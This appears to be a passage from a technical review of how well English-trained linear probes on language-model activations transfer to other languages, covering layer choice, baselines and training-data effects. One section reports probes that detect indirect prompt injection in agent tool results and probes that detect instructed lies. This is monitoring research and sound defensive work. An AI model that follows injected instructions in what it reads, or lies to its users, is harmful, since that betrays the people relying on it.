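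In Qwen2.5-7B, the English-trained probe was 89% accurate on English and 79% accurate on Khmer at the layer where transfer was best. Khmer was the hardest target for every training language. Probes trained on high-resource languages had the best accuracy in their own language but transferred poorly to low-resource ones, while the Khmer probe performed about equally well in every language. Xiao and colleagues found the same patterns in Llama models and in Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. They suggest that activations for high-resource languages also contain the features that matter in low-resource languages, but not the other way round.

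The ten-point fall is measured against the English score. High-resource languages had the best baselines, so the transfer gap for Khmer is probably smaller than ten points. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so part of the fall may come from shifted scores rather than a worse ranking. The team's corrections, covered in a later section, suggest that shifted scores cause much of the fall.

The asymmetry between transfer directions can also depend on whether scores are compared with a baseline. Suppose the English probe scores 89% on English and 79% on Khmer, and the Khmer probe scores 81% on Khmer and 84% on English. (The last two scores are invented.) By raw score, transfer is better from Khmer to English (84%) than from English to Khmer (79%). By transfer gap, it is worse, because the Khmer probe is 5 points below the English baseline while the English probe is only 2 points below the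 Khmer baseline. A hard test language lowers every probe's score, so unequal scores in the two directions don't by themselves show that one language's features contain the other's.

### Confidence probes

*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) provides the most complete evidence of good transfer. Its linear probe predicts whether a model's short answer is correct, much as the hallucination detectors do. The probe averages activations across layers, using a learned weight for each layer, and computes one score from the result. The researchers tested it in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese on MKQA, whose questions started as real English search queries, and on exam questions from Global-MMLU that still make sense without answer options. GPT-4.1 models judged whether the answers were correct.

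The main results in *Shared Doubt* use a probe trained on French, but the paper also reports the full matrix. The table below shows the English-trained probe's AUROC at the last token of the answer, followed by the baseline for the test language.

| Test language | Llama 3.1 8B, MKQA | Llama 3.1 8B, exam | Qwen3 8B, MKQA | Qwen3 8B, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
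| Spanish | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| Polish | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.80 |
| Japanese | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.79 |

The median gap is 0.05, far below what the hallucination detectors lost on factual questions. Even here, comparing the English probe's scores across languages can hide a loss. On MKQA in Qwen3, it scores 0.78 on both English and Japanese, while a probe trained on Japanese scores 0.87 on Japanese.

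Single entries in the matrix can vary widely between models. On MKQA in Japanese, the English probe beats the French one by 0.78 to 0.64 in Qwen3, but the French probe beats the English one by 0.77 to 0.64 in Llama. A study with only one model could have reached either conclusion about which language transfers better. Kyriakou and colleagues find that transfer, averaged over models and question sets, broadly weakens with linguistic distance. They also note that the most distant language is consistently the hardest target but not necessarily a poor source. Because they subtract each target's baseline, this is better evidence of asymmetry than raw scores are.

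The baseline probe, trained on the target language, can be poor. At the last token of the question, before the model has answered, Llama's English-trained probe scored 0.67 on Spanish MKQA, while the Spanish-trained probe scored only 0.60. A negative gap like this probably means that the Spanish probe didn't learn the signal well, since English data is unlikely to be intrinsically better for reading Spanish activations. A developer should try to improve the Spanish probe before relying on the gap.

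The English probe's ranking of answers also transferred better than its probabilities. On Russian MKQA questions in Llama, its AUROC was 0.74, but its expected calibration error was 0.52, against 0.11 for the Russian probe. This error is the average difference between the probability a probe gives and the share of answers that are correct. Llama answered only 17% of these questions correctly, so most of the error must come from overconfidence. Kyriakou and colleagues link poor calibration to differences in the model's accuracy between languages. The drop from 38% accuracy in English to 17% in Russian would explain only about 0.2 of the error if the probe were otherwise well calibrated, so its scores have probably shifted upwards as well. A deployer who trusts answers above a fixed probability would accept many wrong Russian ones.

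For a probe that will raise flags, it therefore makes sense to fill in the matrix twice more, once with the detection rate and once with the false alarm rate, both measured at the threshold set on the training language.

### Prompt injections, lies and grammar

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as office work and messaging, and built a Chinese copy with the same structure. The probe predicts whether the latest tool result contains an injected instruction, using Qwen3-8B's activations from just before the model responds. The tasks, attacks and agent instructions used for testing were all absent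 from training.

The English probe scored 0.975 on English and 0.940 on Chinese, and the Chinese probe scored 0.953 on English and 0.976 on Chinese. The transfer gaps are small, at 0.036 into Chinese and 0.022 into English. But on Chinese, the English probe ranks 6.0% of pairs the wrong way round, two and a half times the Chinese probe's 2.4%. A probe trained on both languages scored 0.972 on English and 0.981 on Chinese.

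*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies has an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was instructed to make false statements about capital cities. The scores didn't change when Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match the length of the longer prompts that asked for lies (about 73 tokens on average).

*Rift* doesn't report same-language baselines for this test, but the score is perfect and no baseline can exceed 1, so the gap can't be above zero on these texts. It is less clear what the probe detects, because a roleplay instruction produced the lies while the honest prompts were plain questions, and matching their lengths doesn't remove the difference in wording. In another experiment, Nyoma trained probes on lies from the roleplay and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. Within the same model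 family, the average AUROC was 0.873. Changing how the model was told to lie therefore lowered the score more than changing the language did, which suggests that the perfect scores are partly due to the shared roleplay format.

A very easy task can also hide a large change in the activations. In the first section's example, the two groups were 2σ apart, and a turn of 60 degrees lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.16. If the groups are 10σ apart, the same formula gives an AUROC of 0.9998 after the turn, which rounds to 1.000. So a perfect score shows that the probe works on those texts, but not that the direction is the same in both languages. The probe could still miss subtler lies in the same language.

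A transfer gap of zero can also come from a probe that has learned nothing. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, the grammar probes had baselines at chance in four languages. An English probe that also scored at chance in those languages would have a gap of zero, the same as if it had transferred perfectly. Transfer gaps should therefore always be reported with their baselines.

### What the successful cases have in common

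The table below compares the transfer gaps. It leaves out the false-premise probes because Xiao and colleagues scored them by accuracy, which can't be compared directly with AUROC.

| What the probe detects | Where it reads the model | Transfer gap from English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to factual questions | Last layer | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions | Last layer | 0.02 to 0.07 |
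| Correct answers to open questions | Weighted average of all layers | −0.02 to 0.16 |
| Injected instructions | Layer 25 of 36 | 0.036 |
| Instructed lies | About two-thirds of the way up | None measurable |

Having plenty of training text in the target language probably helps a probe transfer, but it is neither enough for good transfer nor always necessary. The confidence, injection and deception probes were tested on languages with plenty of training text. Kyriakou and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect worse results in languages that are less well represented. But German has plenty of training text too, and the hallucination detectors still lost 0.12 to 0.26 on German factual questions. The harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues built from ten languages, meanwhile, ranked prompts well in many low-resource languages.

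Fixed templates can make transfer look easy, but only if they differ between the positive and negative examples, as they do in the deception test. The factual questions about capitals also follow a template, "What is the capital of X?", but correct and incorrect answers share it, so it doesn't help the detector tell them apart. Templates don't help the confidence probes either, so their moderate losses are more informative than the perfect scores for lies. In the injection test, the attacks follow a few set patterns, and a Chinese copy that keeps the benchmark's structure may preserve some of them. Testing on unseen attacks makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

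The remaining possible explanation is which layers each study reads. The probes that transferred well mostly drew on layers before the last, where languages tend to share more. The hallucination detectors and the confidence probes are the most comparable, since both predict whether short answers are correct. On factual questions, the detectors lost at least 0.12 in German. The confidence probes lost at most 0.07 in French and Spanish, which are hardly closer to English than German is. Removing middle layers from Kyriakou and colleagues' probe made it worse, while removing late ones sometimes improved its scores on unseen languages. This fits the idea that signals read from the last layer transfer poorly.

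The two studies also differ in their models, in the answer token they read and in whether the probe is linear, so comparing them can't show whether the choice of layer explains the gap. Training linear probes at every layer on mTREx would help to separate the causes. If the gap shrank only in the middle layers, the choice of layer would explain it. If it also shrank at the last layer, the detector's hidden units would be the more likely cause.

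## Choosing the layer at which to read the model

A linear probe can read any layer, but the layer where it scores best on held-out English texts is often a poor choice for other languages.

The same thing can happen within English. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements told true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they reliably mistook true statements for false ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. A developer who tested only on the simple statements would not have known to avoid layers 4 to 10.

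### Difficulty probes in 21 languages

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, measured how the choice of layer affects probe performance across languages. Their probes estimate how hard a mathematics problem is. They used 3,975 competition problems, each with a difficulty score between 0 and 1 based on how often people solved it, and had GPT-5.1 translate them from English into 20 other languages. They used the same training, validation and test split in every language.

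For each model, language and layer, the team trained a linear regression to predict difficulty from the activations at the prompt's last token, then tested it on all 21 languages. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and true difficulty, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes did best near layer 30 on average when tested in their own language, and near layer 16 when tested in another. The study then calculated how much performance a probe loses on other languages if it stays at the layer that is best for its own, and how much it loses in its own language if it moves to the layer that most often transfers best.

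| Model | Layers | Best layer, same language | Best layer, other languages | Loss on other languages at the same-language layer | Loss in own language at the transfer layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 30.1 | 15.7 | 0.190 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 24.1 | 9.2 | 0.226 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 14.2 | 6.5 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 19.9 | 13.0 | 0.051 | 0.024 |

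In all four models, moving to the earlier layer loses much less performance than staying at the later one. These results are averages over all 21 training languages, not for English alone. But the same-language peaks in Llama-3.1-8B cluster tightly around one late layer, so English is unlikely to be an exception.

The choice of layer can account for most of the transfer gap. Llama-3.1-8B's probes scored 0.816 on average within a language and 0.775 between languages when each pair used its best layer. Keeping the same-language layer lowers the between-language score by 0.190, which implies an average of 0.585 and a gap of 0.231. Using the best layer for each pair would remove more than four fifths of that gap. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives a gap of 0.112, and the choice of layer explains a little under half of it.

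The loss is larger where the two best layers are further apart. They are 14 or 15 layers apart in the two larger Llama models, and seven or eight in the other two. (An appendix to the paper attributes a "larger separation" to Qwen3-8B, but the reported layers put it closest together there.)

The loss of 0.190 somewhat overestimates what a developer could recover. Civelli and colleagues compared the same-language layer with the best layer for each pair of languages, and they chose the best layer using the test problems themselves. A developer who must use one layer for all languages would recover less. Luck in picking the best layer can't explain much of the 0.190, though, because a rank correlation on about 600 test problems has a standard error of only about 0.02. Luck might explain much of the small losses in the last column.

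Mathematics may also be an unusually easy case, because formulas and digits look much the same in every language. Problem length, the number of formula symbols and similar surface features each correlated with difficulty at 0.32 or less on average, far below the probes' scores, so no single feature explains those scores. A probe could still combine several of them.

### Layer curves for other properties

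Transfer also rose and then fell with depth for the false-premise probes of Xiao and colleagues. It peaked in the middle layers of Llama models and slightly higher in Qwen models, then weakened in the final layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19 of 28. Civelli and colleagues call their transferable layers "shallow", but the best ones lie between a third and half of the way up the network, so a developer shouldn't go to the very bottom.

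In a bachelor's thesis, *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) trained probes for XNLI's task of judging whether one sentence implies another, using parallel sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. In Olmo 3 7B, a model trained almost entirely on English, the English probe still had an F1 score of 0.90 on English at the last layer. (F1 penalises both missed cases and false ones, and 1 is perfect.) But probes trained on English or Japanese transferred worse to other languages from the late layers than from the middle ones, while probes trained on Spanish or Dutch transferred about equally well from both.

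In Olmo, probes trained on the other three languages did badly on Japanese at every layer, although probes trained on Japanese worked well on those languages in the middle layers.

The thesis also tested Tiny Aya Global, which was trained to be multilingual. Its transfer scores varied erratically from layer to layer and often fell below the score from always guessing the most common answer. Two more training passes on the target language raised the scores substantially but hardly changed the probes' weights (the cosine similarity with the old weights was at least 0.998). One possible reason is that the probes' outputs had shifted. If the mean activations for two languages are far apart, a tiny change in the weights can move every output by a lot. F1 depends on where the boundaries between answers lie, so a layer can look bad for transfer when only its probe's boundaries need to change. AUROC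 avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on those boundaries.

In the confidence probes of Kyriakou and colleagues, the learned layer weights at the last token of the answer are higher for middle layers than for early ones. Probes trained on different languages also rank the layers similarly, with an average correlation of 0.69. These weights aren't direct evidence about transfer, because each probe was trained on one language. Giving every layer the same weight worked about as well, probably because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a linear probe can still find the middle layers' signal in the average. A plain average is therefore a reasonable fallback for a developer with no labelled data outside English, although the test languages were all fairly well resourced.

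For some languages, English probes may not transfer well at any layer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of English probes with those of probes trained on 15 other languages. For high-resource languages, the similarity often peaked in the middle layers and then fell slightly. For Tamil, Telugu and Oriya, it typically stayed below 0.3 at every layer of Qwen-1.8B. In that model, probes for the truth of statements about cities did no better than guessing in these three languages, so a weak signal may partly explain the low similarity. Reading a middle layer doesn't guarantee transfer between better-resourced languages either. The grammar probes in *The Score Is Not the Structure* read the middle layer of their model, but still transferred less well as the typological distance between languages grew.

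For some properties, choosing the layer by same-language accuracy does little harm to transfer. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used this method to choose the layer and token position for negation probes in four languages, and the probes still transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of languages. This may be because probes in the middle layers were already perfect in their own language. Relevance probes, which predict whether a passage answers a query, are a clearer example. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), which used texts originally written in each language, transfer peaked in the middle-to-late or late layers, much like same-language performance, though less sharply.

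A good layer for one probe may be wrong for another, even in the same model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, whereas difficulty probes trained and tested in the same language did best near layer 30. The best layer also differs between models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that the best layers for applying English toxicity features to other languages were deeper in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B.

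### Why the last layers transfer poorly

The usual explanation is that the last layers are already producing words in the output language. Xiao and colleagues connect their curves to a three-phase account from *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In this account, a model first processes the input in the input's language, then works in English or another dominant language, and finally converts the result to the output language.

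This would explain why the best layer for English can be a poor choice for other languages. In the last layers, English activations may contain a shared signal for the property along with cues tied to the English words the model is about to write. A probe trained on English learns to use both because both improve its score. It then scores lower on Swahili, where the English cues are missing or mean something else. In the earliest layers, the model may not have computed the property yet.

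The difficulty results fit this explanation. A shift in the language mean can't have caused the loss of 0.190, because rank correlation, like AUROC, is unaffected by such a shift. A weak signal can't have caused it either, because same-language probes did best in those late layers. The remaining possibility from the first section is that the direction for difficulty differs between languages.

Middle layers still encode which language a text is in. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) could identify the language with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding. A threshold set on English may therefore fail on other languages even at middle layers.

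The hallucination detectors' large losses on factual questions may come from reading the last layer, though this is untested. Datta and colleagues chose that layer because an earlier study had found no gain from using others, but a layer can work as well as any other in one language and still transfer badly to other languages.

The choice of layer probably doesn't fully explain why detectors do worse in another language. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) built detectors for English and Arabic from features that span the network, namely how much the activations and attention change between every second layer, and from the probabilities of the generated tokens. In all six models, the detectors did worse in the other language than in the one they were built for. This evidence is indirect, because a detector that reads changes between layers may transfer differently from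 one that reads the activations themselves.

### How to choose a layer

Researchers should choose the layer using held-out languages, excluding English and every language in the final test. The results above show why English is a poor guide. Choosing the layer on the test languages makes transfer look better than it is.

Suppose all 32 layers of a model are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.80 on Swahili, and the test set has 100 positive and 100 negative texts. The standard error of each layer's measured score is then about 0.03. The highest of 32 independent scores would be about two standard errors too high, at roughly 0.86. Neighbouring layers' scores have similar errors, which reduces the effect, but even if the 32 layers are equivalent to only five independent ones, a researcher who reports the best score will report about 0.84 on average, which is 0.04 above the true value.

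More test data would shrink this error, but a developer working in a language without labelled data would still have no way to find the layer that works best for it. The score from that layer therefore doesn't show how well a probe would do if its layer had to be chosen in advance.

Suppose the final test will cover Urdu and Swahili. The procedure is then:

1. Train the English probe separately at every layer.
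2. Score all of these probes on other languages, such as Hindi, Turkish and Amharic. If the data are parallel, use questions that don't appear in the final test in any language.
3. At each layer, average the AUROC over those languages, then smooth the result over neighbouring layers to reduce noise. Pick the layer with the highest score, not the smallest transfer gap, which is also zero where every probe fails.
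4. Fix that layer and run the final test once on Urdu and Swahili. Train their same-language baselines at the same layer. In the difficulty study, letting each baseline use its own best layer would have raised it by at most 0.024 on average.

The languages used to choose the layer should resemble the test languages in script, resource level and distance from English. In Olmo, the English-trained probe still worked well on Spanish in the late layers, so a developer who chose the layer using only Spanish might have picked a late layer that does worse on other languages.

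If there are too few languages to set some aside, the researcher can rotate them. To test on Urdu, the researcher chooses the layer using all the other non-English languages, then does the same for Swahili and each of the rest. The chosen layer may differ between tests, but it never depends on results from the language being tested. Large differences between the chosen layers would suggest that no single layer suits all the languages.

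## Finding the cause: little training data or a distant language

When an English-trained probe does badly on Urdu, there are two common explanations. The model may have been trained on too little Urdu, so that it represents the property only weakly. Or Urdu may differ so much from English in structure that the model represents the property well enough, but along a different direction. In the first case, no correction to the probe will help much, although training a later model on more Urdu might. In the second, a probe trained on a few hundred Urdu examples should find the direction.

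Having little training text in a language should usually lower the same-language baseline, while structural distance from English should widen the transfer gap without changing the baseline. But a model that has read little Urdu may also represent it separately from English, which would widen the gap too. The two explanations differ more clearly on where an English probe should fail. Japanese is far from English in structure but plentiful online, while Belarusian is closer but scarce. The probe should therefore work well in Japanese and badly in Belarusian if lack of text is the cause, and the reverse if distance is.

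The two causes are hard to separate in most languages, because those far from English often have little training text too. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that sharing one model among many languages hurts low-resource and distant languages most. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes statistically, using seven models' scores on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. Resource class, typological distance, script and language family together explained 79% of the differences between languages on knowledge tests and 92% on reasoning tests. But when the team estimated separate effects for resource class and three kinds of distance, only resource class had an effect clearly above zero, and only on the reasoning tests.

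These are benchmark scores, but a study of probes has the same difficulty. If the amount of training text and the distance from English correlate at 0.8 across languages, the margin of error on each one's separate effect is about 1.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A study would need nearly three times as many languages to make up for that.

### Grammar probes in seventeen languages

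Saman Rahbar's *The Score Is Not the Structure* shows how this affects a probing study. Rahbar trained the agreement probes described earlier on the model's activations at the verb, using 180 sentence pairs per language (163 for Basque), and tested each probe on the other sixteen languages. Transfer accuracy tended to be lower between typologically distant languages (a correlation of −0.66), which on its own would be good evidence for the distance explanation.

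The correlation depends partly on four languages whose probes did no better than guessing, even when tested in the language they were trained on. Probes tested in their own language were 73% accurate on average, and the Finnish one reached 90%. But accuracy was 49.7% in Arabic, 49.3% in Turkish, 43.3% in Urdu and 37.5% in Hindi, where guessing would give 50%. When Rahbar dropped these four languages, 156 of the 272 ordered language pairs remained and the correlation weakened to −0.47, so distance explained 22% of the variation in transfer instead of 43%.

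The correlation may have weakened from −0.66 to −0.47 because the four dropped languages are among the five most distant in the sample, so dropping them removes most of the long distances. A correlation weakens when the range of one variable narrows, even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. Age, for example, predicts height well across a whole school but poorly within one class. Under the usual assumptions (a straight-line relationship with constant scatter), a 40% narrower spread of distances would be enough to produce the whole drop without any measurement error, so the drop doesn't show that half of the original effect was measurement error.

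Rahbar looked for a fair comparison by dropping every possible set of four languages, 2,380 in total. Only three other sets were as distant as the failing four, and dropping them gave correlations of −0.33, −0.46 and −0.48. These sets are hardly independent, since the reported distances imply that each one is the failing four with Basque replacing one language. With this sample, Rahbar therefore could not remove the long distances while keeping the bad probes, or the reverse. Dropping four languages also leaves only thirteen, so the plausible range for the weaker correlation is wide, from −0.77 to +0.18.

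Rahbar doesn't know why the four probes failed, and suggests little training text, tokenisation or a different way of encoding agreement. A shortage of examples for the probes is probably not the reason, because Basque had the fewest and still reached 75.5%. Basque also fits neither main explanation well, little training text or a distant language, since it is the second most distant language in the sample and has much less text online than Turkish or Arabic. The Hindi score is 2.7 standard errors below chance, which a weak signal alone wouldn't produce, and Rahbar suspects reversed labels or a wrongly marked verb.

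Rahbar correlated distance with raw transfer accuracy. Correlating distance with the transfer gap instead would take little work and would remove the part of the decline that comes from hard target languages, at least in the thirteen languages with a working baseline.

### Steering with the same directions

Rahbar also used the probes' directions as steering vectors. While the model processed sentence pairs in one language, Rahbar added a direction from the same or another language, then measured how much this raised the probability of the grammatical sentence relative to the ungrammatical one. The results are in nats, units of natural log-probability. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds in favour of the grammatical sentence by about 2.7. The effect of random directions of equal size has been subtracted from all the results below.

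Steering with a language's own direction raised the preference by 6.21 nats on average. Another language's direction raised it by 2.85, so directions do carry over between languages, with a little under half the effect. Own-language steering worked in sixteen of the seventeen languages, and so in at least three of the four where the probe failed. In those languages, the model may have a usable signal for agreement that a probe at another layer or token could find. This is only a hint, because the own-language directions came from probes trained on all the data, including the test sentences, which may explain some of the benefit.

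If the direction rotates more between more distant languages, steering should weaken with distance. It seemed to, with a correlation of −0.22 across 272 language pairs. The p-value of 0.0006 assumes that the pairs are independent, but they aren't. Each language appears in 32 pairs, so if Turkish is unusual, all 32 of its results are affected.

A permutation test can account for this. If distance had no effect on steering, it wouldn't matter which language had which place in the table of distances. Rahbar therefore shuffled the language names in that table 10,000 times and recomputed the correlation each time. All the pairs with Turkish move together in each shuffle, whereas shuffling the pairs one at a time would break up these groups and make the trend look much less likely to be chance than it is. A correlation as strong as the real one appeared in 15.5% of the shuffles (p = 0.155), so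 the steering trend could easily be chance. The probe result passes the test, since none of the 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as strong as −0.66.

Seventeen languages are too few to rule out a moderate effect of distance on steering. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found such an effect in four models and fifteen languages. For each language, they trained a direction that controls one grammatical choice. For example, copying the value along this direction from "The men near the cabinet" into "The man near the cabinet" should make the model continue with "are" instead of "is". They then tested each direction the same way in other languages. For all three constructions and at every position they tested, a direction worked less well the further the new language was from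 the one it was trained on.

This is better evidence for distance than the probe correlation. The models handled nearly all the test sentences correctly, and the analysis gave each source and target language its own average, so a few languages where everything fails couldn't alone produce the trend. Boguraev and colleagues also found that distance is correlated with shared tokens and related vocabulary, so syntax itself may not be the cause.

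The study found little sign that the amount of training text matters, but its data could hardly have shown an effect, because almost all the languages it compared have plenty of text. In mGPT, the only model in the study with public training data, it compared each language's overall transfer with its number of training documents. The correlation was 0.23 for verb agreement, 0.20 for object questions and 0.72 for pronoun gender, each from 7 to 13 languages.

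### Evidence for training data

The early evidence that too little training data is the cause comes from Li and colleagues, who trained and tested probes within each of 16 languages. In Gemma-7B, probes for true statements about cities were 99% accurate in German, French, Spanish and Indonesian, but 76% in Hindi and 54% in Oriya. Indonesian isn't related to English, so its high score supports the training-data explanation.

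Other scores don't follow the amount of training text. Chinese scored only 76% in the same model. In Qwen-7B, Hawaiian reached 65% and Turkmen 67%, while Hindi, which has far more text, scored 50%. Hawaiian and Turkmen use the Latin alphabet, so city names may look similar to the English ones, but Kazakh also reached 67% and is usually written in Cyrillic. All the non-English statements were translated with Google Translate, so translation errors could also have lowered some scores.

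Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed an "assistant" direction for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. They took the model's average activation when it answers as its usual self and subtracted its average when it plays a character. The direction's cosine similarity to the English one ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, and it tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.77).

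Noise explains little of the low similarity (0.378) between the Swahili and English directions. Swahili directions from two separate runs had a similarity of 0.886, and English directions from two runs had a similarity of 0.969. If the noise in each run is independent, removing it would raise the Swahili-English similarity only to 0.378 / √(0.886 × 0.969), or about 0.41. The directions differ by more than noise can explain, so having little training text may change a direction as well as weaken a signal. If so, a wide transfer gap with a good baseline doesn't prove that structural distance is the cause.

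Yoo and colleagues also put text share and distance from English in one regression, and only text share had a clear effect. However, they measured lexical distance, which compares short lists of basic words and not grammar, so a structural explanation remains possible. They also used machine translation without human checks, and poor translations into low-resource languages could produce part of the text share effect.

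### What Common Crawl share measures

A language's share of the pages in Common Crawl is a reasonable guide to how much of its text is easy to collect. It doesn't measure what a particular model was trained on, because developers filter the pages, add other sources and often repeat text in rarer languages. It also doesn't cover the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which matters for a safety probe. Even a small share can be a lot of text, since 0.05% of 15 trillion tokens is 7.5 billion tokens.

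How much training data a model has in a given language can depend heavily on its developer. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen1.5 tends to translate internally into Chinese, whereas other models tend to use English. They attribute this to a largely Chinese training corpus. If so, the share of web text that is in Chinese probably understates how much Chinese the model was trained on.

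Chinese has one of the largest Common Crawl shares in the study by Yoo and colleagues, but the similarity between its assistant direction and the English one is only 0.62, the lowest of any high-resource language. If more training data brings a language's direction closer to the English one, Chinese should be a close match, especially if Qwen3 was trained on even more Chinese than the web share suggests. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model learned a partly different persona in Chinese, shaped by rules on politically sensitive topics. Another possibility is that models share fewer directions between English and a language that has a very large corpus of its own.

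Researchers can avoid the proxy by training the models themselves. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and one of 15 other languages, with a corpus of the same size for each. They counted the English grammar questions that a bilingual model got wrong and an English-only model got right. When the bilingual models trained on both languages from the start, these errors were only weakly related to the other language's distance from English (an absolute rank correlation of 0.37, which could be chance). When they trained on only the other language for the first three quarters of training, the correlation rose to 0.74 and the slope more than doubled.

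So distance may do more harm when one language dominates training, as English does in most large models. The two causes would then reinforce each other, and neither would be solely responsible. This evidence is limited because starting English late also gave the model less English, and the experiment measured grammar scores rather than probe transfer.

### Uneven tokenisation

A third possible cause is the tokeniser. Developers usually build its vocabulary from text in which English is common, so it splits text in other languages into more, shorter tokens. A probe that reads the last token may then read only a fragment of a suffix, and one that averages over tokens includes many that mean little on their own.

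Tokenisation is also hard to separate from training data. *The Token Tax* (2025) found lower accuracy in languages with more tokens per word in all 50 combinations of model and subject it tested, but it notes that languages with little text also tend to have more tokens per word. When Yoo and colleagues put measures of both tokenisation and training data in one regression, each was still clearly related to how similar a language's assistant direction was to the English one. Tokenisation may therefore account for part of what looks like an effect of data.

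The best test changes only the tokeniser. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 one-billion-parameter models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Every tokeniser had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, but some covered 419 languages and others only two to twenty. The team measured how often a sentence's activation was closest to that of its own translation. This happened much more often in the first nine of the 16 layers when more of the vocabulary went to the languages in the study. For English and German, the first layer with at least 90% correct matches moved from layer 13 to layer 10.

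This suggests that an English probe may need to read a later layer in a badly tokenised language than it does elsewhere. But better tokenisation hardly changed how much training on one language helped with another. That benefit also stayed smaller for Arabic and Chinese than for German and French under every tokeniser, so uneven tokenisation doesn't explain the difference. Von Rad and colleagues studied only two languages in each group and didn't test probes. Their models are public, so someone could train English probes on them and measure the transfer gap under each tokeniser.

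### Comparisons that separate the causes

A few well-chosen comparisons can show more than a correlation over many languages in which everything varies together.

| Comparison | What stays similar | If text is the cause | If distance is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese and Spanish | Both have plenty of text | Similar transfer gaps | Wider gap in Japanese |
| Belarusian and Russian | Structure | Worse results in Belarusian | Similar results |
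| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters | The language itself | Worse results in the script with less text | Similar results |

Averaged over both models and both question sets, the same-language baselines for the confidence probes from Kyriakou and colleagues are between 0.79 and 0.80 in all five languages other than English. The average transfer gap from English is about 0.03 for French, 0.04 for Spanish, 0.06 for Polish, 0.07 for Russian and 0.08 for Japanese. This order is explained by distance from English and not by the amount of text, since Russian and Japanese have at least as much text on Common Crawl as French and Spanish. The evidence is thin, however, because more than half of the Japanese average comes from one result, Llama's on MKQA, and Russian and Japanese differ from English in script as well as structure.

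The choice of model also matters. Ramos Fernandez found poor transfer into Japanese in Olmo, but we can't tell whether language distance or a lack of data caused it, because Japanese is both distant from English and scarce in Olmo's mostly English training data.

Ivanova found nearly parallel refusal directions for English and Belarusian, which suggests that a language with little training text can still share a direction with English. Belarusian may benefit from its similarity to Russian. If so, distance from the nearest well-resourced language could matter more than distance from English, but most studies measure only distance from English. Comparing Belarusian with a language that has equally little text and no well-resourced relative would test this.

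Writing one language in two scripts, as in the Serbian test of feature labels covered later, changes the tokens but keeps the grammar fixed. If the English probe does much worse in one script, structural distance from English can't be the reason. The cause could be the tokeniser or the amount of text in that script, and comparing tokens per word in the two scripts is a first step towards telling them apart. Hindi and Urdu seem to offer a natural version of this experiment, since they share most of their grammar but use different scripts. The probe failed on both in Rahbar's study, but this is only weak evidence that their grammar is the cause, because there are doubts about the Hindi data.

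The cleanest test of the data explanation would keep the language fixed and change only the amount of training text. A researcher could take an open model, continue training it on Urdu, and measure the Urdu baseline and the transfer gap at several points along the way. They would need to retrain the English probe at each point, because the extra training also changes the English activations. A second copy of the model, trained for just as long on English, would show how much of any change comes from the extra training itself. The tokeniser and Urdu's distance from English stay the same throughout, so if the baseline rises or the gap narrows only in the copy trained on Urdu, the added Urdu text is the reason.

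## Correcting a probe: subtracting language means, projecting, and resetting the threshold

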